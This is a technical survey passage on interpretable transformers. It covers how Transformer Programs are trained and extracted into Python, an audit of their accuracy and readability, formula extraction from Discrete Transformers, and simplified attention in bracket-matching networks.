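Max-Neural-LP translates exactly into rules because its designers restricted the model before training it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman and colleagues applied the same idea to small transformers and called the results Transformer Programs. Each finished network converts exactly into Python code, so the code is a faithful account of the network. The open questions are whether training can find a good program under such constraints and whether a person can follow the result. An audit by Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, found serious problems with both. It also found that a network can do well during training but lose most of its accuracy when it becomes a program.

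### Named variables and matching tables

A Transformer Program replaces the residual stream, where all contributions overlap, with separate named variables at each position, each stored in its own block of entries. The initial variables are the token and its position. Each variable takes one of *k* values, marked by a single 1 in its block. Each attention head adds a new variable without changing the existing ones.

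Each head learns which variable to use as the query, which as the key and which as the value. It also learns a matching table, with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Every row contains exactly one 1. If the query and the key are both positions, for example, a 1 in row 5 and column 4 means that position 5 attends to position 4.

The head then selects a single position. If several positions match, it selects the nearest, and if none matches, it selects a marker at the start of the sequence. The hand-programmed transformer in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) instead attends to nothing when no position matches. Because the head copies from only one position, its output is always one of the *k* values rather than a blend.

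Allowing only one key value per query value keeps the code short but makes some simple relations awkward to express. Hand-written sorting programs in RASP rely on "less than", under which a query of 5 has to match every key from 0 to 4. Friedman and colleagues tried tables with several matches per row, but the resulting models performed about as well and were harder to understand.

A head that copies from one position cannot count, so the design also includes counting heads. These use the same kind of matching table but add up a number from every matching position. In the first layer that number is always 1, so the sum is the number of matches. Counting heads in later layers can also add up earlier counts.

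A script converts each per-position network into a lookup table. Each network takes two variables and returns one new value. With 16 values per variable, there are only 256 possible pairs, so the script runs the network on all of them and records the outputs.

The classifier that produces the model's answer stays continuous. For each possible answer, it looks up a real-valued weight for each variable's current value and adds the weights, then picks the answer with the highest total. If a variable is a count, the classifier multiplies the weight by the count. Friedman and colleagues described the model in 2023 slides as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. The classifier's weights go into a separate file that the Python code reads.

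### Sampling discrete choices with Gumbel-softmax

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. A discrete choice, such as whether a head reads the token or the position, cannot be adjusted in small steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option a probability and train the probabilities, using the method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016).

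Suppose a head has three variables to choose from, with probabilities π of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One way to draw a choice is to take the logarithm of each probability, add a random number *g* from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and pick the largest sum. This picks each option exactly as often as its probability requires. Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax:

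$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here τ is the temperature. If the three random numbers happen to be 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the sums are about −0.49, −0.20 and −1.91. The second option wins this draw, although the first would win half of all draws. How clearly it wins depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
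|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 3, the head reads a mixture of all three variables, while at 0.01 it reads almost nothing but the second. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off. Low temperatures give nearly discrete samples, but the training signal varies widely from one draw to the next. High temperatures give a steadier signal, but for a model unlike the desired discrete one. They advise starting at a high temperature and finishing at a low one that is still above zero.

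Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01, typically over 250 passes through the training data. They apply the method to the choice of variables, every row of every matching table and the selection of positions. At the end, they fix the most probable options.

### A program that looks up earlier letters

The smallest example in the 2023 work reads sequences of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. The model has to return the number that followed that letter earlier on, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For `a1b2b2a` the answer is 1. The model has two layers with one head each, and it got every example in a held-out test right. Here is one typical rule from each head's code, with comments added:

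```
# head 1: query = position, key = position, value = token
if q_position in {5}: return k_position == 4

# head 2: query = token, key = head 1's output, value = token
if token in {"a"}: return attn_1_output == "a"
```

Head 1 copies the token from the previous position. Head 2 looks for an earlier position where head 1 copied the current letter. That position comes just after the letter's previous appearance and holds the number the model needs.

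| Position | Token | Head 1 copies | Head 2 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start marker | start marker |
| 2 | 1 | a | start marker |
| 3 | b | 1 | start marker |
| 4 | 2 | b | start marker |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 (from position 4) |
| 6 | 2 | b | start marker |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 (from position 2) |

A new letter has no match, so head 2 defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can turn into "unknown". The code also wrongly pairs the last possible position, 9, with position 0 instead of position 8 in head 1's table. No accuracy score would reveal this error, because there is no later position to use what head 1 copies there.

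Researchers had already found this pair of steps in ordinary transformers, where they call it an induction head. Larger programs are rarely this tidy. Friedman and colleagues read a sorting program of about 300 lines that was more than 99 per cent accurate. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the first places of the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones. Finding a 1 makes the answer 1 more likely in the first two places, and finding a 4 makes 4 more likely from the third to the sixth. The program sorts by adding up many such hints, some sensible and some brittle.

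### Results against ordinary transformers

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on the seven algorithmic tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP, with at most 8 tokens per input, or 16 for tasks with brackets. On five tasks, including sorting, reversing and checking brackets, the programs got over 99 per cent of output tokens right. They reached 98.40 per cent on the double histogram (how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one), but only 75.69 per cent on frequency ranking (listing the distinct tokens from most to least common). Without the counting heads, accuracy fell from 100 to 83.20 per cent on the plain histogram (how often each token occurs) and to 55.89 per cent on the double histogram.

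Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap widened when Friedman and colleagues increased the input length and vocabulary size to 16. In the worst case, the programs fell more than 50 points behind.

The programs did better on real text. The table gives an F1 score for named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports) and accuracy for the other tasks. The baseline for named entity recognition tags each word with its most common label, and the baseline for the other tasks ignores word order.

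| Task | Baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

This is less impressive than it looks, because on the last three tasks a baseline with no attention comes within about two points of both transformers. Making attention discrete could hardly have lowered the program's scores much on those tasks. Classifying questions is a better test, and there the program scores three points below the ordinary transformer and nearly eleven above the baseline. The ordinary transformers were also small models trained for each task, starting with ready-made word vectors, rather than large pretrained language models.

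The named-entity program does show what readable code can offer on real text. It describes each word by a few learned categories, one of which contains "at", "In" and "Saturday". An attention head copies the category of the preceding word, and if that word is in this category, the classifier is more likely to label the current word a place.

### Correct programs that training does not find

Hard attention can express less than soft attention, which might explain some of the accuracy lost on longer inputs. Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the loss to training, because they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of the tasks.

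Friedman and colleagues examined one such case closely. To reverse a sequence, a first head finds the end marker, whose position gives the length. A lookup table subtracts the current position from the length, and a second head copies the token at the resulting position. Two layers with one head each are enough. With 16 tokens and 16 symbols, however, a model of this shape trained from a random start got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. The researchers then started most of the parts at their correct settings, left others random, and trained the model three times for each combination. The lookup table's contents and the classifier started at random every time.

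| Other parts that started at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables the lookup table reads | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Head 1's matching table | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Head 1's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Head 2's matching table | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Head 2's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

The model learned to subtract with little trouble, but it struggled to learn where to attend. Friedman and colleagues conclude that a single random part in either head is enough to make training fail. Their figures support this for every part except head 1's matching table, where one run still reached 99.1 per cent. A likely reason for the failures is that a correct matching table doesn't help a head that reads the wrong variable, so training doesn't reward finding one without the other.

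In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments with a wider range of model sizes and mostly matched or exceeded the original scores. They too had trouble with reversal. As they trained on longer sequences, up to 40 tokens, the models failed even on their training data.

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, argued that training with Gumbel-softmax settles on mediocre programs. As the temperature falls, their method shifts towards sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also made the attention heads more flexible. They reported a rise from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent on the double histogram and from 76.44 to 80.80 on frequency ranking. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40 per cent on the double histogram with the original method, so the larger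 gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes themselves for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78 to 64.98 per cent.

### The soft model, the hard model and the Python code

Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models on nine tasks. These were the original seven plus two versions of adding numbers of one or two digits, one with letters that mark each digit's place. Earlier studies had scored the share of individual output tokens that were right. Lee and colleagues also scored whole sequences, where one wrong token makes the answer wrong. For the best model on each task, the two measures could be far apart:

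| Task | Tokens right (%) | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with place letters | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

Much of the difference between token accuracy and whole-answer accuracy is arithmetic. If a model gets each of seven tokens right 83 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all seven right only 27 per cent of the time. In addition and frequency ranking, the token score also counts filler after the end of the answer, which is probably easier to predict than the answer itself. These scores are for the best models. Three of the five addition models with the same settings as the best one, differing only in their random starting points, never got a whole answer right.

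The audit distinguishes three things that might each be called a Transformer Program. The soft model is the network during training, when a head can still read a mixture of variables. The hard model is the same network with every choice fixed to one option. The Python code is converted from the hard model. Friedman and colleagues' design makes the hard model and the code equivalent, but nothing ensures that the soft model agrees with either.

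In one addition run, using training data that Lee and colleagues had improved, the soft model got 90.50 per cent of answers entirely right after 71 passes through the data. The program they extracted from the network at that point got 14.16 per cent right. The scoring rules differed slightly, but the program's score ignored filler, so if anything it had fewer tokens to get right.

On the default schedule for a run of 500 passes, the temperature would still have been about 1.3 after 71 passes, high enough for heads to blend their options. Suppose a head draws 60 per cent on one variable and 40 per cent on another, and later components have adapted to this mixture. When the head's choice is fixed, those components receive only the first variable, an input they were not trained on. The three-position head whose answer changed from yes to no failed in the same way, but here each error passes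 through several layers.

Waiting for the temperature to fall does not avoid the loss. The same addition model ended its 500 passes at 56.12 per cent, down more than 34 points from its peak. On the double histogram, all five models in one experiment exceeded 99.89 per cent while soft, but their final scores were 100.00, 96.90, 92.10, 77.28 and 32.01 per cent. High accuracy in a soft model is therefore poor evidence that a similar discrete program will be accurate. Friedman and colleagues measured their named-entity models after fixing the choices, so that score already includes any such loss.

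### A correct count without a label

One histogram program answered every input in its test sample correctly. Lee and colleagues then searched for errors with Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or shows that there are none. An existing tool translates the hard model and the task definition into conditions that are satisfied by any input of a given length on which the two disagree. The translation could contain mistakes, so Lee and colleagues ran the Python code on each input Z3 found and counted it as a failure only if the code's answer was wrong. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) develops automatic checks for C-RASP programs, using existing tools for verifying dataflow programs.

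The search found an input of seven copies of the value 4. The correct output is seven at every position, but the program returned six. Its code shows why. A counting head matches each 4 with every 4 in the input and adds 1 for each match, which correctly gives seven. The classifier then selects an answer from the column headings of its weight file, which run only from 1 to 6 because the training data contained no example with the answer seven.

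Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols require a seven in the output, so a random training set of 20,000 inputs will probably contain none of them. Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model of the same size on every possible input, and it failed on 42. Six were the inputs that require a seven. The other 36 contained a value that occurred six times, and a missing label can't explain those failures because this model had a label for six. At about one failure in every 8,000 inputs, a random test of 2,000 would miss them all more than three times in four.

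Lee and colleagues then retrained the model from five random starts, with 45 per cent of the training examples drawn from a generator that favoured high counts. All five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, which proves them correct for inputs of this size. The code was useful even before the retraining, because any fault in it was certain to be a fault in the network.

The same remedy of adding high-count examples made sorting worse. Models with the usual training data failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs, and models with the extra examples failed on 48. After about 30 attempts with different data mixtures, Lee and colleagues got one sorting model with no failures. Checking also slows down quickly as inputs get longer. For one double-histogram program, the solver took about 100 minutes to cover inputs of six values and had not finished those of seven values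 after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 seven-value inputs instead.

### Readable code with weights that are hard to read

Errors in frequency ranking were more persistent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the best original program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second place through the code and found a head that had correctly counted four 4s. They then separated that count's contribution to the classifier's totals from everything else. They did the same for a larger program, trained on more data with many tied counts, which returned 4, 1, 1.

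| Contribution to the second place | Original: 3 (correct) | Original: 4 (chosen) | Retrained: 3 (correct) | Retrained: 1 (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the correct answer was ahead until the correct count was added. The retrained program's head counts the 3s in the input and correctly finds two. The classifier multiplies this count by about −4.06 for the answer 3 and by about 1.07 for the answer 1, so through this term every additional 3 makes the answer 3 less likely. Nobody would write such a rule, and the weight presumably makes sense only as a correction to other weights in the sum. The final choice was also extremely close, since another wrong answer, 4, had a total of 13.766.

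The programs can also reach correct answers in equally strange ways. In one of the retrained histogram models, one head counts seven 4s at each of seven positions, and another adds these counts up to 49. The count of seven alone favours the answer six, but the program outputs seven because the 49 contributes 192.605 to that answer and only 102.845 to six.

So the discrete code defines each feature exactly, but the decision depends on a sum of real numbers that a reader can only interpret as a whole. Neural-LP had a similar problem, where many weak chains together produced predictions that no single rule explained. The extracted program here is complete, because the weight file records every term. But each of the two ranking programs has 96 heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of code, and a count can affect the answer through later tables as well as directly. Lee and colleagues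 could explain individual errors but did not work out how either program ranks. Oosterlaar and colleagues had also tried to read their extracted programs and found the flow of information too hard to follow at scale.

Better training would not necessarily fix this. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct frequency-ranking program by hand that needs only two layers. It counts each symbol, records where each first occurs, and looks up the answer in a table whose size grows roughly as *N*<sup>*V*</sup>, where *N* is the length of the input and *V* the number of possible symbols. For a length of 8 and six symbols, the table has about 260,000 entries. More compact programs may exist, but this one satisfies every constraint meant to make Transformer Programs readable.

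## Recovering formulas from a transformer trained with discrete attention

A Transformer Program converts exactly into Python, but the code can run to thousands of lines, too many to follow. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) accept an approximate translation to get a shorter one. Their Discrete Transformer works with ordinary numbers instead of categories. After training it, they use statistical tests to identify what each attention head does and fit formulas to the parts that calculate. The result often simplifies to one line of algebra, such as "add the current number and the previous one". The design does not guarantee that this line matches the network, so the match must be tested separately.

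### Turning a recurrent network into a lookup table

The method builds on MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and stores information about earlier items in a vector called the hidden state. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and collects the hidden states that the network produces as it runs.

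On many tasks these states form tight clusters or a regular grid. Suppose the state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 0.2 plus 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS replaces the states with these integers, and the network becomes a lookup table.

MIPS then looks for a short formula that reproduces the table. This is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression adjusts the coefficients of a formula that the researcher has chosen, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself. For adding two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit, the core of the program that MIPS found is

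```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the two digits, `b` is the carry, and `^` means "exclusive or". The new `a` is the digit to write down and the new `b` is the next carry, as in addition by hand.

Michaud and colleagues obtained a perfectly accurate program for 32 of their 62 tasks. Some of the rest failed because small irregularities in the hidden states put wrong integers in the table. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network computed with continuous quantities that do not form a grid. The 62 tasks include only those that their recurrent networks could learn perfectly.

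### Separating movement from arithmetic

The Discrete Transformer is designed to make this search easier. At each position it keeps a list of separate numbers, starting with the input. Every module appends one number without changing the others, much as each component of a Transformer Program adds a named variable.

Attention heads only move numbers between positions. A head selects one number from the list as its query and one as its key, and converts both into vectors to compare them. It adds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance between positions, then selects one position and copies a number from there unchanged.

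Each arithmetic module is a tiny network that selects two numbers from the list at its own position only and returns a single number. A final linear output multiplies every number on the list by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

All the choices start soft and become discrete as annealing lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1. On five tasks, Zhang and colleagues tracked the gap in error between the soft and discrete versions, a gap that was large in some of Lee and colleagues' models. The soft network's error dropped first, and the gap closed slightly later, as the choices settled.

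They also varied the speed of annealing in a deliberately oversized model that predicts the motion of a weight on a spring. Its mean squared error was 0.0037 when they annealed over 25 passes through the data, 0.0000024 over 50 and 0.0000004 over 100. Slower annealing presumably also meant more training, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Naming the heads and fitting the formulas

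To identify what a head does, Zhang and colleagues run the network on validation data and test whether the head's attention weights fit a pattern of looking back a fixed number of positions, such as one, or of selecting the largest or smallest number in a window of recent positions. They replace the head with a line of Python if the weights fit one of these patterns on a large enough share of positions.

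For the arithmetic modules, PySR, a symbolic regression tool, searches for formulas that fit recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and recombines them at random, and favours those that are short and fit well. The search stays small because each module has only two inputs.

The researchers assemble the formula by working backwards from the linear output. They drop numbers whose output weights are negligible and replace each remaining number with its definition, until only the original input is left. An algebra package then simplifies the result.

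Their program for the parity of the last two bits shows each step. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both attention heads passed the test for "one position back", and one arithmetic module combines the two bits. With clearer variable names and the two identical heads merged, the calculation is

```
m      = 3.57*(prev - 0.41)*(cur - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*m + 0.17*cur + 0.17*prev
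```

Multiplying out the brackets gives roughly 0.99·cur + 0.99·prev − 2.00·cur·prev + 0.01. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to cur + prev − 2·cur·prev, which is correct for all four pairs:

| cur | prev | cur + prev − 2·cur·prev | Code as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −0.014 |

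The small errors in the last column probably come from rounding the constants for print, since the parity program's reported error is about 0.00000001.

### Which rules came out

The benchmark has 24 tasks on whole numbers and five on continuous quantities. The continuous tasks are an exponential moving average, the height of a falling object, a linear and a quadratic drop, and a damped oscillator. Zhang and colleagues report complete success on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. The table gives the trained networks' mean squared error on some of these tasks, averaged over three runs:

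| Task | Mean squared error | Rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the last two bits | 4.9 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | Yes |
| Running sum, modulo 3 | 9.7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | Yes |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 8.8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | Yes |
| Larger of the last two numbers | 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | Yes |
| Balanced brackets | 0.021 | No |
| Binary addition | 0.025 | No |
| Binary division by 3 | 0.22 | No |
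| Motion in a magnetic field | 112 | No |

Errors on the continuous tasks ranged from 1.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for the moving average to 8.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for the falling object. MIPS cannot handle such tasks because it needs hidden states that correspond to bits or integers.

All four failures began in training, before rule extraction. On division, for example, always answering one half would give an error of at most 0.25, so the network had learned almost nothing.

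The failures may share a cause, which is that the network's last answer doesn't contain everything it needs to compute the next one. On tasks with a running result, the network receives its earlier answers as part of the input. The last answer is all it needs to continue a running sum. But in the bracket task, the last answer shows only whether the brackets balance, not how many are open. Division needs a remainder and addition needs a carry, and neither appears in the last answer. A recurrent network can keep such quantities in its hidden state, and MIPS did recover binary addition from one.

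The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. Of the 24 whole-number tasks, 22 correspond to tasks in the MIPS benchmark. The Discrete Transformer recovered 18 of these 22, and MIPS recovered 19. MIPS recovered only 13 of the 40 benchmark tasks that Zhang and colleagues left out, so its success rate rises from 52 per cent on the full benchmark to 86 per cent on the selected tasks.

The omitted tasks include recognising palindromes, detecting perfect squares and finding the most frequent digit, none of which has an obvious short formula in two variables. Excluding rules that the design cannot express is reasonable in a test of extraction, but it means the success rate of 20 out of 24 applies only to tasks that suit the design. Someone trying to recover an unknown rule cannot tell in advance whether the design can express it.

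The Discrete Transformer would not necessarily fail on all the omitted tasks, since some look easy, such as adding the last three numbers. It did struggle with the parity of the last three bits, which Zhang and colleagues tried separately. A two-layer model with two-input modules had a typical error of 0.47, little better than always answering one half. It could have computed the parity of two bits in one module and combined it with the third bit in another, but training did not find this solution. Modules with three inputs solved the task.

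Larger networks produced longer programs for the same rule. The program for adding the last two numbers ranged from 22 to 123 lines, depending on the number of layers and modules. The extra lines came largely from several heads copying the same number. A penalty on the output weights cut one such program from 78 lines to 22.

### Agreement with the network and with the known rule

Each step of the extraction uses data from the network, with tests run on its attention weights and formulas fitted to its modules' outputs. The final check, however, seems to compare the finished program with the correct answers rather than with the network's outputs. On division by 3, the program's reported error is 0.469, which is the square root of the network's squared error of 0.220 against the correct answers. The same relation holds on the magnetic task, where the program's reported error is 10.6 and the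 network's squared error is 112. There would be no reason to expect this match if the check measured the error between the program and the network.

This matters little where extraction succeeded, because if the program and the network are both very close to the correct answers on the same inputs, they must be close to each other. The failures would have been more informative because Jacovi and Goldberg's standard requires a faithful program to reproduce the network's mistakes, but it is unclear from the reported errors whether the extracted program does so.

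Michaud and colleagues also judged their programs by how well they performed the task. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, to prove that the program for binary addition is correct for every pair of ten-digit inputs. The proof does not cover the recurrent network the program came from.

Some of the Discrete Transformer's programs do show that the method picks up what the network learned. In the gravity task, the network predicts an object's position *p* from a series of forces *f* and its own earlier answers. The standard rule is

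$$p_t = 2p_{t-1} - p_{t-2} + f_t - 1$$

Multiplying out the extracted program and rounding to one decimal place gives something else:

$$p_t = 1.5\,p_{t-1} - 0.5\,p_{t-3} + f_t + 0.5\,f_{t-1} - 1.5$$

The second equation is also correct. The standard rule for the previous step relates *p*<sub>t−2</sub> to *p*<sub>t−1</sub>, *p*<sub>t−3</sub> and *f*<sub>t−1</sub>, and substituting it into the first equation gives the second. Someone starting from the physics would be unlikely to write the rule this way, so this form almost certainly reflects the weights.

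Zhang and colleagues obtained similar evidence by restricting the network. A normal model computes the larger of two numbers arithmetically as prev + max(0, cur − prev). When they removed the arithmetic modules, the extracted program instead used heads that select the largest number in a two-position window. The two programs give the same answers, but the difference between them reflects a real difference between the networks.

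The formulas for individual modules are weaker evidence of how the network calculates. The program for "and", which should return 1 only if both bits are 1, includes this step:

```
m = 0.19*(3.28*(x - 0.49)/(y - 0.52) - 3.06)
```

Combined with the rest of the program, the formula gives the right answer to within 0.01 for all four pairs of bits. But the module is a small network whose output is made of straight-line pieces, so it cannot divide one input by another. The parity module likewise cannot multiply its inputs. PySR found curves that pass through the few points it was given, and other curves would have fitted equally well. For example, |cur − prev| also gives the parity of two bits, and straight-line pieces can produce it exactly.

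The choice makes no difference when the inputs are bits, but it matters for other inputs. The program for the running sum modulo 3 also contains two divisions. It adds the new number to the previous remainder and is right to within 0.02 for totals from 0 to 4, the only totals possible with inputs of 0, 1 and 2. The program contains a curve that fits these five totals, not a rule for all whole numbers, so for a total of 5 it returns about 1.3 instead of 2.

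Programs that compute running results also depend on the length of the training lists. To continue a running sum, the extracted code adds the last answer to the number nine positions before it. That is the right number when ten inputs come before the answers, but it would be wrong with twenty. The code is probably faithful to the network here, since the network trained only on lists of ten. Simplifying the code to "add the next number" would hide this limitation.

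### Heads that fit neither pattern

Most of the attention heads that Zhang and colleagues found on their benchmark fit one of the two patterns, but some fit neither. In the program for "and", one such head had disordered attention weights, but neither the later modules nor the linear output used its result, so leaving it out was safe. The researchers describe the other unmatched heads as similarly redundant or negligible.

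On other tasks an unmatched head could be essential. Neither pattern describes a head that looks for a matching symbol, like the second head in Friedman and colleagues' program for looking up earlier letters. Zhang and colleagues tested two tasks outside the list. For retrieving a value by its key, they added "select the position with an equal key" as a third pattern. For averaging all the numbers so far, they kept soft attention and added the average as an operation. Both programs were accurate, with typical errors of about 10<sup>−10</sup> and 0.0003. But the researchers had chosen the tasks and knew what to add. If the rule were unknown, the test would show only that a head matched nothing, and someone would have to work out the missing pattern by hand.

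A head can also pass the test despite exceptions, because it needs to fit the pattern only on most positions. The first position may be one such exception. The extracted code for "one position back" returns 0 there, since nothing comes earlier. From there, the network's head can attend only to the same position, so it would copy the first number unless the input includes padding.

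## Replacing soft attention by one-hot attention in bracket-matching models

The Discrete Transformer's heads are trained to select single positions. Ordinary transformers sometimes come close without such training. When they learn to match brackets, a head in the second layer often gives nearly all its attention to one earlier bracket. Replacing this with one-hot attention, which gives that bracket all the attention, changes very little on most test strings. On deeply nested strings, however, the one-hot version gets more answers right than the network it is supposed to describe.

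### Balanced brackets and nesting depth

A Dyck language consists of every string of brackets in which each opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. With three types of bracket, `([]{})` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, define it with one rule:

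$$X \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; \langle_i\, X\, \rangle_i\, X$$

A balanced string *X* is either empty (ε) or an opening bracket of some type *i*, a balanced string, the closing bracket of type *i* and another balanced string. The nesting depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones:

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Still open | Closing bracket allowed next |
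|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `([` | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | `({` | `}` |
| 5 | `}` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | none | none |

Researchers score models on closing brackets, because opening brackets are largely unpredictable, while at most one closing bracket is ever correct. The correct one depends only on the most recent bracket still open. A conventional program keeps the open brackets on a stack, a list that it adds to and removes from at the same end. A transformer has no stack and has to find the bracket some other way. Most experiments limit how deeply brackets nest. Yao and colleagues justify this by noting that sentences rarely embed clauses more than three deep.

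### Depth first, then the bracket

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which brackets could come next. The second layer's attention was "virtually hard", going almost entirely to the last unclosed bracket, or to a marker at the start of the string if every bracket was closed.

Yao and colleagues then worked out by hand how two layers could do this. In the first layer, a head attends equally to every position so far. Opening brackets have the value 1 and closing brackets −1, so the average at position *i* is the depth divided by *i*. At position 5 above, the average is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/5, or 0.2. The rest of the layer undoes the division and turns the depth into a direction, so the vectors of two positions point the same way only if their depths are equal.

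In the second layer, each position looks for the most recent opening bracket at its own depth. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* is

$$20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)+\frac{j}{n}+2\,o_j$$

Here *D* is the maximum depth, **d** is the direction that stands for a position's depth, *n* is the length of the string, and *o<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. With a maximum depth of 2, position 5 gives these scores:

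| Position | Bracket | Same depth? | Recency | Opening? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 80.0 | 0.17 | 2 | 82.2 |
| 2 | `[` | 71.6 | 0.33 | 2 | 73.9 |
| 3 | `]` | 80.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 80.5 |
| 4 | `{` | 71.6 | 0.67 | 2 | 74.2 |
| 5 | `}` | 80.0 | 0.83 | 0 | 80.8 |

Position 1 has the highest score, so the next closing bracket can only be `)`. Softmax would give position 1 only about 0.7 of the attention, but Yao and colleagues specify hard attention for this head, which gives position 1 all of it. Hard attention matters even more when several opening brackets share a depth, because then only the small recency term separates their scores. A trained network with soft attention has to learn wider gaps between its scores.

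### Three simplified copies of one head

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues tested whether what they call proxy models of such a network behave like the original. Each proxy model is a copy of the network in which a simpler component replaces one part.

They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Their test sets separate different kinds of novelty. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so `([])[]` and `{()}()` have the same structure.

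| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The types of bracket | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The order of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting up to 20 deep | About 75% |

The accuracy figures cover closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match. The networks mastered unseen structures later in training than seen ones. The split by structure comes from *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), which had already found that transformers keep improving on new structures long after their scores on familiar data level off.

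The trained networks looked much like Yao and colleagues' construction. The first head attended broadly and the second found the last open bracket. But the first head favoured the start marker, and its values also encoded each bracket's type and position, which are not needed just to compute depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that another algorithm may run alongside the expected one.

They simplified the second head in three ways. One method used singular value decomposition to project the head's queries and keys, which have 32 entries each, onto the few directions along which they vary most. Another clustered them into groups. Both methods depend on a sample of training strings, while the third, one-hot attention, needs no data.

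Clustering produced something close to a readable rule, which one could summarise as "attend to brackets at your own depth". With 16 query groups and 16 key groups, most query groups corresponded to one depth, and the nearest key group usually had the same depth. But the groups did not show how the head picks the most recent bracket at that depth, and some groups mixed depths that were two apart.

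### Gaps in both directions

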